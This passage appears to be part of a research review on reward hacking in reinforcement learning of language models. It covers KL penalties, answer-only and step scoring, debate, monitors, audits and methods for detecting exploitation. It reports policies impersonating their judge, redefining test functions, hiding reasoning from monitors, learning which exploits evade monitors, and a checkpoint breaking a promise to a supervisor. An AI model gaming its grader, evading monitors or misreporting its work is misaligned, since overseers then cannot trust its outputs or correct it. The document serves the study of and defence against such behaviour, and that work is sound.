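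The penalty's effect on answer length depends partly on how the algorithm applies it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that PPO subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token. Longer answers then accumulate more penalties, which may discourage length. GRPO instead adds the KL divergence to the loss. Switching from PPO to GRPO could therefore remove a pressure against long answers even if the coefficient stayed the same.

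The penalty is also a weak defence when long answers are already common. If the initial model gives the favoured length 10% of the time, always giving it adds a penalty of only $2.3\beta$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. It studied methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, so the result may not carry over to GRPO. But the result suggests that a tight budget may favour length over harder improvements, because length can change with little KL divergence.

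A stronger penalty worked most clearly in a case where answers had become too short. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained a model with an all-or-nothing reward for avoiding false statements. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the model earned the reward by writing brief, uninformative answers. With a coefficient of 0.003, it stayed informative and still made fewer false statements.

That is hard to explain by the optimum alone. For an exploit that starts with a probability of 1%, a coefficient of 0.003 only prevents a takeover if the exploit gains less than about 0.014 in reward. Brief answers may have had such a small advantage, or the stronger penalty may have delayed the exploit past the end of the run. A much longer run at 0.003 would show which explanation is right.

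### Exploits that the initial model already produces

The penalty protects best against text that the initial model would hardly ever write. In overlap training, this includes the stray fragments in summaries from models trained on ROUGE, which a strong KL penalty should suppress much as the next-word loss did. The penalty should do much less to prevent a fluent answer with one wrong word. The initial model may write "increases" instead of "decreases" in the warfarin answer fairly often, so the wrong answer incurs little penalty and still earns a high reward.

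A KL penalty also does little to discourage hedging if the initial model hedges. On MATH, Kwiatkowski and colleagues' initial Llama model was right 17.1% of the time when it always took the most probable token, but only 10.8% when it sampled. It already spread its probability over several answers, so a penalty toward it would not make a policy commit to one. Similarly, if the initial model's reasoning traces have little effect on its answers, staying close to it preserves that weakness. No one seems to have tested either effect by varying the penalty's coefficient.

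The penalty can also play a part in training a learned critic. Cai and colleagues derive the critic's training rule by assuming that the policy has reached the KL-penalized optimum $\pi^*$ for the critic's current reward, and the formula for $\pi^*$ doesn't hold without the penalty. The derivation is a reason to keep the penalty in their method, but it isn't evidence that the penalty stops the policy from exploiting the critic, and none of their ablations removed the penalty.

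## Does scoring only the answer reduce exploitation?

Scoring only the answer stops a policy from inflating its score through its reasoning trace. It does not stop exploits in the answer itself, and it does not directly reward sound reasoning. Scoring the steps can do so, but a policy can often exploit an inaccurate step score more easily than an answer score.

### What the scorer reads

On the warfarin question, a scorer that reads only the answer sees one sentence about the drug's effect, so a confident or padded trace can't influence the score. A wrong answer that resembles the reference can still pass, and so can a right answer that came from a guess or from reasoning unconnected to it. Longer answers also leave more room for persuasion, since an essay can include headings, invented requirements and claims of correctness.

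A scorer that reads the whole response can detect when the answer contradicts the trace. But the policy can then raise its score by writing a trace that looks sound, even if it isn't.

Scoring each step gives credit for sound work before a final mistake and withholds it from a lucky guess. It also gives the policy more rewards to collect. If a correct answer earns 1 and each approved step earns 0.1, ten obvious steps earn as much as a correct answer.

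### A judge that never read the trace

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge read the question and the policy's visible solution, but not its trace, and had no reference answer. The policy still exploited the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell.

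The exploits were in the visible solution. The policy wrote comments in the voice of the judge, used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained this kind of impersonation, and by 60% of the way almost all did. Over training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 to 500 words and became more superficial.

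Kenton and colleagues did not test a judge that could read the trace, so we can't tell from their experiment how much hiding the trace helped. But hiding it is not enough to prevent exploitation when the answer includes a full worked solution.

### What training does to a trace that nobody scores

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalizing bad thoughts in the trace can teach a model to hide them and keep misbehaving undetected. They proposed training only against monitors that read the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that traces can become misleading even then, for two reasons. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start writing safe-looking traces. Second, because the output follows the trace, a safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper's two remedies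 improved task performance and made the traces more useful for monitoring, compared with ordinary training.

The same could happen with reference-based rewards. A trace in the expert's style may make an expert-sounding answer more likely, and training would then reinforce that style even though only the answer is scored. This seems to be untested.

Grading the trace directly can also damage it. *CLARity* (2025) describes a two-stage method in which a language model grades the reasoning. When the researchers removed the first stage and used the grader throughout training, responses became much shorter and a judge rated their quality lower. The paper suggests that the policy learned that simple, superficial reasoning scored higher, and that it may have hidden complex reasoning to avoid penalties.

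### An exact comparison of answer and process rewards

The access-rule task in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of reward, because a program can compute both exactly. Each rule allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and a program can check all 124,416 possible requests. The model states the decision and cites the features that explain it.

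A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the decision regardless of the other features, and that contains no smaller set with the same property. Let $E$ be the set of features the policy cites and $M$ the set of features that appear in at least one minimal sufficient reason. Precision is $|E\cap M|/|E|$, and recall is the largest share of any single minimal sufficient reason that $E$ covers. The true reward is the F1 score of precision and recall, minus penalties for excess length and a wrong decision.

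The researchers trained the policy for 150 steps, either with this exact reward or with one of the seven faulty ones. The policy's true reward on held-out rules was 0.731 before training. When a cell has two figures, they come from two runs.

| Training reward | True reward afterwards | Steps with no learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Decision only | 0.714 | 137 |
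| Sufficiency (do the cited features fix the decision?) | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 75 |
| Random errors in 5% of features | 0.821 | 0 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Random errors in 30% of features | 0.641 | 0 |
| Similar features treated as one | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Out-of-date rules | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language model picks out the cited features | 0.865 | 26 |

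The sufficiency and recall rewards produced the padding mentioned earlier because neither penalizes extra features. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when three decided the case. If those three were the only relevant ones, its recall was 1 and its precision 3/8, for an F1 of 0.55, but the sufficiency reward gave it the maximum score. Random errors weakened the learning signal. Out-of-date rules, merged features and the language model kept most rankings intact and did little or no harm.

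The decision-only reward saturated because every response already contained the right decision. All the rewards in a group were equal, so their advantages were zero and the policy stopped learning. The final true reward of 0.714 is within the margin of error of the starting value, so the policy lost little of its existing ability, but it did not improve as it did with the exact reward.

This result depends on the decisions being easy. An answer-only reward still provides a training signal on hard questions, where some responses are right and others wrong, as the success of RLVR shows. A process reward can also saturate. When the researchers trained on 14 real access policies, which needed only short explanations, even the exact reward gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps.

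The paper also predicts how much each reward will cost the policy:

$$\text{loss of true reward}\approx\beta\,s\,u$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the reward scores the worse of two explanations higher, and $u$ is the share of training steps that give any signal. The fitted $\beta$ is 1.81 for rewards that score explanations too high on average and 0.77 for rewards that score them too low. For the decision-only reward, $s$ is about 0.5 and $u$ is 13/150, so the predicted loss is about 0.08. The actual loss relative to the exact reward was about 0.16.

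On a second software framework, overrating again did more harm than underrating, but the coefficients from the first framework did not hold. The sufficiency reward led to losses of 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 on the first. One saturated decision-only run kept an almost perfect reward but lost 0.094, as much as the sufficiency run with the same seed. The paper recommends erring towards a strict scorer and penalizing irrelevant reasons.

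### Step rewards when the check is approximate

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also found that an exact check of the steps helped. They trained 100-million-parameter models on synthetic arithmetic stories, each built from a graph of which quantities depend on which, so a program could compare every step of a solution with the graph. Adding this check to the reward reduced reward hacking and improved accuracy on complex problems.

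Most reasoning has no such graph, and approximate step rewards have done worse. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for resembling human ones. When the reward measured recall, the model wrote too many critiques and did worse on benchmarks. The researchers switched to F1, but in longer training the model repeated identical critiques, its responses became excessively long, and its outcome reward fell. They then had the similarity scorer check for repetition first.

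*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found the same split in a model that edits videos through a series of actions. A judge rewarded good habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on the result. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, probably because the model spent too many of its limited interactions on these habits. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 fixed this. The average score across three types of task was then 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on the outcome alone, so the process reward no longer did harm but added little.

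*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that no process reward worked on any of its three model sizes or two datasets. The researchers tried several ways of splitting the trace into steps, and scored the steps using judges, rules and the model's uncertainty. Even the rewards that looked plausible suited only one type of task.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates models that score outcomes as the most resistant to reward hacking, and says that models that score steps are more prone to rewarding long, empty ones. But it attributes the resistance to checking against the true answer. A judge that compares prose with a reference doesn't make that check, so this ranking may not hold for it.

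### Spending a few audits

Changing what a scorer reads changes which errors it accepts, but the remaining errors can't be detected from its verdicts alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this limit for any fixed scorer in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Suppose two situations have the same questions, policy and scorer, but every accepted answer is correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. The scorer returns the same verdicts in both, so a monitor that uses only the training records can't tell the situations apart. For the same reason, no adjustment based on those records alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also risking correct ones.

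The reward can therefore rise while correctness falls. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the scorer accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the scorer never rejects a correct answer, as the proof assumes, the share of correct responses is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, correctness falls from 0.30 to 0.24. In a simple simulation, correctness rose when $q$ started at 0.1, rose and then fell when $q$ started at 0.3, and fell throughout when $q$ started at 0.5.

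Moya and colleagues' remedy is to audit some accepted responses with a trustworthy check and push the policy away from the errors this finds. A plain push could also make correct responses less likely. They therefore remove the part of it that would change how fast acceptance grows:

$$u=-\lambda\,P_\perp\nabla p_{\text{audited errors}}$$

Here $u$ is the correction to the update, $\lambda$ is its strength, and $P_\perp$ removes any component along the ordinary reward update. Acceptance then grows as before, so any reduction in accepted errors means an equal gain in correct responses.

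The researchers tested this on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The scorer checked only the last two digits, an extreme form of answer-only scoring. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on 30% correct responses, 30% exploits and 40% rejected responses.

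| Training | Correct on test prompts (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.2 |
| GRPO, all accepted responses audited | 97.2 |
| GRPO, a quarter of accepted responses audited | 95.2 |

With GRPO alone, the scorer accepted 99.4% of the responses. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses worked nearly as well as auditing all of them, probably because there was essentially one exploit and a few examples were enough to suppress it. Wrong legal or medical answers vary much more. Audits in those fields would also need experts, and checking a quarter of all accepted responses in a long training run would be a lot of work for them.

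### Debate before a weaker judge

To counter exploitation of their judge, Kenton and colleagues trained the same model to play two opposing roles, solver and critic. The solver writes a solution, the critic critiques it, and the judge reads both before deciding whether the final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. If a share $r$ of the votes favours the solver, the solver's reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1-r$. The judge never reads either role's private trace.

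Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training with the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak under debate, so developers without a checker would not have to guess when to stop training.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. With a weakened judge, which could not reason before voting and had to answer in under 50 words, the critic invented quotations and errors. Letting the solver rebut the critique brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

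Other changes to the scoring did not help. Showing the judge two solutions at once sped up exploitation, and making the solver write numbered steps with length limits lowered peak accuracy. Using a frozen critic or allowing draws was no better than having no critic.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the solver's first answer after training. The critic may therefore argue dishonestly, as long as this makes the first answer better. They concede that limiting the length of the critic's responses may also stop it from explaining subtle errors.

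Debate also takes more compute to train. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver. They tested debate only on mathematics, without giving the judge a reference answer. A reference might help a critic find real errors, but it could also help the critic attack correct answers that are worded differently from the reference.

### Penalizing or removing suspect responses

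A developer can also keep the scorer and add a monitor that flags likely exploits. *Steering RL Training* compares subtracting a penalty from a flagged response's reward with screening, which leaves the response out of the update. It trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems that the model could also pass by redefining the function that tested its code. Without a monitor, the trained models did this on 79% of test problems.

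With a perfect monitor, the exploit rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Both groups of models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. The difference in exploit rates was larger with weaker monitors. Across all the monitors, exploitation rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run.

Screening does not train the policy to avoid an exploit, and related behaviour can keep increasing. In this experiment, responses that solved the problem but also redefined the test function stayed in the updates. Screening out many responses also leaves a small batch, so the few exploits the monitor misses have a large effect. However, screening preserved slightly more programming skill than penalties did, about 2.3 points at the same monitor accuracy, because penalties also discourage correct code that the monitor flags by mistake. Each setting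 had only three runs.

The advantage of penalties looked weaker in a follow-up by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which used ten runs per setting and trained for 400 steps instead of 200. Most runs still ended in exploitation when the monitor was a language model judge or a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations).

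A simple calculation shows how accurate a monitor has to be. Passing the tests earned 3, and code that compiled earned 0.5. Wong and colleagues estimate that with a monitor that is right 90% of the time, exploiting earns an average of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. These figures fit a penalty of 3 and a 35% chance of solving the problem:

$$3.5-0.9\times3=0.8,\qquad 0.35\times3+0.5-0.1\times3=1.25$$

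By the same calculation, the two strategies earn the same when the monitor is about 82% accurate. But accuracy before training can be misleading, because the policy learns which exploits get past the monitor. With the judge's penalties, the share of exploits that included a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the judge missed these exploits slightly more often. Artificial monitors that made random errors 10% or 30% of the time did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

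Wong and colleagues also tested a task closer to reference-based training, in which a patient's question suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. The model earned a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer, or 0.5 for agreeing with the patient instead. Using lessons from the programming task, they built better monitors for this task and a biography-writing task. Some of these monitors kept exploitation at the level it had before training.

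### Safeguards compared

The last six safeguards in the table come from earlier sections.

| Safeguard | Exploit it reduces | Evidence | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only scoring | Persuading the judge through the trace | No direct comparison; Kenton and colleagues' policy fooled the judge through its visible solution | No direct pressure for sound reasoning; saturates on easy answers |
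| Exact step checking | Right answers with wrong reasons | True reward about 0.87, against 0.71 for the answer alone, in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* | Needs a task that a program can check fully |
| Fading out the step reward | Overuse of rewarded steps | 0.568, against 0.559 for the outcome alone | Little gain over the outcome alone |
| Audits of accepted answers | Wrong answers that the scorer accepts | 95.2% correct, against 2.2%, in Moya and colleagues' test | Trustworthy labels for a quarter of accepted answers |
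| Debate | Persuading the judge | Peak accuracy 74.7%, against 72.6% | Slower training; needs limits on the critic |
| Penalties for flagged responses | Exploits that the monitor recognizes | One serious failure, against four for screening; most runs failed in Wong and colleagues' longer test | Some loss of skill; the policy can learn to evade the monitor |
| Screening out flagged responses | Exploits that the monitor recognizes | Works with a perfect monitor | Fails more often with weak monitors |
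| Removing the question from the judge's prompt | Near-empty answers | Large effect on mathematics | Risky for prose and multiple choice |
| Training the judge on truncated solutions | Near-empty answers | False positives near zero on known phrases | Searches still find new ones |
| KL penalty | Exploits rare in the initial model | Little effect at usual strengths | Strong penalties limit learning |
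| Replay buffer for a learned critic | Returning to old tricks | Higher accuracy with it than without | Critic must keep training |
| Length factor that multiplies the reward | Length drift | Shorter answers with no loss of accuracy | Tested with an exact checker |
| Rewards for causally important reasoning | Detached reasoning | Mixed | Can shorten traces or make the model easier to mislead |

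## How can exploitation be detected without a reliable checker?

Developers would train on any method that detected exploitation reliably and at low cost, because it would make a better reward than the one it monitored. The remaining methods are too slow, too expensive or too indirect to score every response. Researchers have tried panels of stronger judges, the policy's own probabilities, deliberately planted biases, shortened reasoning traces, altered beliefs about the grader, and human audits. Keeping these methods out of the reward also protects them, because the policy is never trained to beat them.

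### A panel that grades the training judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubrics on medical and science questions, changing only the judge that supplied the reward. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on about 92% in both fields. Every 25 steps, the panel graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions in each field, using the same rubrics and grading prompt as the training judge.

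Their exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects, weighted by importance:

$$E(t)=\frac{\sum w\,N^{(t)}J^{(t)}}{\sum w\,N^{(t)}}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N^{(t)}$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous one, and $J^{(t)}$ is 1 if all three panel judges reject it.

Suppose a rubric for the warfarin question has four criteria, and the policy's latest answer only hints that spinach "affects how warfarin works".

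| Criterion | Weight | Training judge: before → now | Panel judges accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the drug's effect decreases | 5 | no → yes | 0 of 3 |
| Names vitamin K as the reason | 3 | yes → yes | 0 of 3 |
| Advises a clotting test | 4 | no → yes | 3 of 3 |
| Advises a steady diet | 2 | no → yes | 1 of 3 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 5 + 4 + 2 = 11. The panel unanimously rejects only the one about the drug's effect, which has weight 5, so the rate is 5/11, or 0.45. The vitamin K criterion doesn't count because the training judge had already credited it. If a majority vote were enough to reject a criterion, the rate would be 7/11, or 0.64.

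With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine, as described earlier, and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The rise is better evidence of exploitation than the level, because a judge makes mistakes even on answers that no policy has adapted to it. The rate also rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical questions with the weak judge.

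Results on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, support the panel's verdict. The policy trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36.0% of cases the answer met only part of the criterion, in 34.6% the judge inferred something the answer left out, and in 29.4% it accepted a loosely related claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. But language models described and classified the mistakes, which may have made the two judges look more alike than they were.

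### Judge error or a faulty rubric?

Comparing the training judge's grades with the panel's on the same rubric isolates the judge's errors. To find faults in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers without it. After medical training with the strong judge, the three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The judge had mostly applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric rewarded the wrong things.

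A stronger judge still limited the decline in quality. On the panel's 7-point scale without a rubric, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

Even without a rubric, the panel was prompted to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one. Some of the disagreement may come from these instructions.

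The same two comparisons would work with reference answers. A developer could treat agreement with the reference as the only criterion and compare the training judge's scores with those of a panel that sees the reference. The panel could then judge the same answers without it. If a policy's scores improve only when the panel sees the reference, the policy may be copying the expert's omissions or mistakes.

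Both comparisons depend on the panel's accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues tested it against about 3,200 expert labels each in medicine and science, using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for passing and failing criteria. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. Their unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, compared with 76.3 and 74.5 for the weak judge.

The strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel checking it, so some of the criteria that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may be the panel's own errors. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because a single dissenting vote removes a criterion from the count. But the rates are lower bounds only if the panel's unanimous rejections are nearly always right, and the expert labels don't show this.

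### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

The panel is costly, because at every checkpoint three expensive models have to grade every criterion for each of the 300 test questions. Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers $y$ to each question, and measure how probable the policy finds those answers without the rubric $C$ and with it:

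$$\Delta=\text{average of}\;\left[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy writes without the rubric much as it would with it.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap tracked the reward computed from the panel's grades, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judges, the gap peaked in mid-training and then levelled off or reversed, while the training reward kept rising to the end. Across three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak. Both losses are small because the panel's reward mostly levelled off instead of collapsing.

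The answers written with the rubric in view did not get worse during training. If they had, the gap would be misleading. Even the untrained model earned 0.75 from the panel on medical questions when it could see the rubric, more than any trained version earned without seeing it.

The gap cannot reveal a faulty rubric, since the rubric defines its target. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, although the panel without a rubric preferred the untrained model. A policy that has a reference answer in its prompt can copy it, and the gap would then measure how probable the expert's wording is, much like a likelihood reward. Nobody seems to have tested the gap with reference answers.

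### Planting a bias to test the detectors

A detector's accuracy is hard to measure when nobody knows which runs contain exploitation or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues avoid this problem by planting the exploit themselves. In the experiment described earlier, their judge's score included a bonus for a chosen feature, such as a certain format or self-praise, and a second score left the bonus out.

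They date the start of exploitation to the first step where both the average difference between the two scores and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature pass their thresholds. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds and use the most common starting step. This method found a starting point in six of their eight runs, and the policy never exploited the bonus in the other two.

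Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers, proposes a possible trick, counts how often it occurs, and narrows down when it began. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a fixed monitor that judged samples from 16 training steps one at a time. The detectors saw the questions, answers, rubrics and overall scores from training, but not the bonus. The errors are averages over all six runs, except in the last two rows.

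| Detector | Average error (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 0 |
| Specialized agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Code running Qwen3.5-plus | 33 | 0 |
| Claude Code running Sonnet | 45 | 0 |
| Claude Code running Opus | 46 | 0 |
| Claude Code running Haiku | 70 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 72, on the runs it caught | 3 |
| Fixed monitor that also sees scores | 100, on the runs it caught | 3 |

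Both fixed monitors missed the exploitation in all three medical runs. In one run, the planted feature was a friendly closing line, which looks harmless in any single answer. It becomes suspicious only when it spreads through the high-scoring answers, and a monitor that reads one step at a time can't detect that pattern.

The agents were better at identifying when exploitation began than at explaining it. In the medical run, the Qwen3.5-397B agent's estimate of when self-praise began was within one step, but it described the trick as a format template. The table also covers only the six runs with exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the detectors would raise a false alarm. Every planted feature left something to count, such as a phrase or a layout. A policy that learned to state a wrong dose with confidence would be much harder to catch this way.

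### Earning the reward too early

Exploits usually take less work than the task itself. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to find exploits that don't show in the reasoning trace. Its method, TRACE, cuts the trace at several points, forces the model to answer from each shortened trace, and records the average training reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the trace kept. CIR, the measure of a trace's causal importance, also cuts the trace, but it tracks the answer instead of the reward.

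Suppose a model answers after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its reasoning trace. If it uses a shortcut, it might score 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for an area under the curve of 0.975. If it works out the answer, it might score 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, for an area of 0.325. An area above the initial model's average counts as exploitation.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained models on mathematics and programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In mathematics, either the prompt disguised the correct answer as the problem's ID number or the checker accepted any negative number. In programming, either the prompt contained the solution or the checker accepted any program with the word "else" in it. The researchers knew the true answers, so they could identify exploits, for example by supplying a wrong ID number and seeing whether the model failed.

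In runs where every training problem leaked its answer, TRACE detected cheating better than large language models that read the traces for signs of it. Its F1 was nearly 1.0 in mathematics, against about 0.7 for the reading models, and 0.6 in programming, against less than 0.1. The reading models also struggled with the negative-number loophole, because some trained models wrote sound reasoning and then added a minus sign at the end.

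TRACE also helped to find a loophole without a prior description of it. The researchers grouped responses by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed, and the model identified the leaked ID numbers.

The method has nothing to cut if the policy stops writing a trace, as the smallest model did under the "else" loophole. It can also raise false alarms on multiple-choice questions, where a model may guess correctly without reasoning, and on easy problems, where models often keep writing after they know the answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalizing high scores during training would teach the policy to delay the exploit until the end of the trace, but they haven't tested this.

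TRACE needs only the training reward, so it could run on a judge or an overlap reward. If a judge rewards headings alone, a policy that exploits this should get its reward wherever its reasoning is cut off, which would give it a high TRACE score. But an honest policy would also score high on long answers such as proofs if it does most of its reasoning while writing the answer. TRACE should therefore distinguish exploits from honest work most clearly when the reference answers are short and the questions are hard to answer without reasoning first.

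### Does the model follow its grader or its users?

When a grader rewards what developers intend, a model that aims for a high score from its grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what the model believes about its grader. A model is considered reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

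They fine-tune one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers in which the grader prefers one coding style and the users prefer another. A second copy reads documents with the preferences swapped. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, the gap is

$$R(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{users prefer not-}f)-R(\text{grader prefers not-}f,\ \text{users prefer } f)$$

A copy that used the style 80% of the time in the first condition and 30% in the second would have a gap of 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents must describe both parties, because models inferred that the other party agreed when the documents described only one.

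To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most tests, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that model's weak training, but the result also shows that the method can miss a tendency instilled by training.

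They then studied four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, while the gaps between the other parties hardly changed. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that valued honesty. With these preferences swapped, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

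Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests also responded more to beliefs about the grader. On short coding tasks, the average gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

The o3 results come from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so finding no gap in a new model might only mean that the documents failed.

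This method measures a model's tendency to seek reward, not whether particular answers are exploits. The policy that collapsed onto a two-word heading needed no beliefs about its judge to do so, and a strongly reward-seeking model may give excellent answers under a good grader. There seem to be no published tests of the method on policies trained with reference-based rewards. A medical version could use documents saying that the grader gives higher scores to long, formatted answers and that doctors prefer short ones.

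### When every judge has the same blind spot

A panel is only informative if its members make different mistakes. The usual way to measure this is the effective number of votes in a panel of $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on pairs of answers where the better one was known. On RewardBench, a standard test for judges, the three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

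Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors more independent, since errors had a correlation of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between these frontier models and small open-weight judges was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three best judges alone.

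*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the 1,000 questions in the main test, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost to shared errors. Some of these questions are ambiguous even for people, but Kohli estimated that difficulty explained only a small part of the loss.

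Two other studies also found that models make similar errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) got about 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations, although its judges from different model families made less similar errors than those from the same family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined 130 models and concluded that their mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

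Training makes shared errors more dangerous than these figures suggest. The tests used fixed answers, whereas a policy moves towards whatever its own judge wrongly accepts. Suppose it finds two exploits, one that fools only the training judge and one that also fools the panel. The panel's disagreement with the training judge reveals only the first. If the developer then fixes the training judge wherever the panel disagreed with it, only the second exploit still earns reward. The invented refusals described earlier were of the second kind, because they fooled the strong model that was supposed to expose them.

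The exploitation rate counts only unanimous rejections, so in the warfarin example, a single panel judge that read "affects" as "decreases" would lower the rate from 0.45 to zero.

| Method | If all the judges share the bias |
|---|---|
| Exploitation rate | Misses the exploit; a single panel judge with the bias is enough |
| Self-internalization gap | Uses no judge, but the evidence that it works is its agreement with a panel |
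| Planted bias | Detects the planted feature, but counts any bias of the unmodified judge as quality |
| TRACE | Can still flag an exploit that takes little reasoning, but not one that takes as much as the task |
| Contrastive beliefs | Can still show sensitivity to the grader, but not which answers are wrong |

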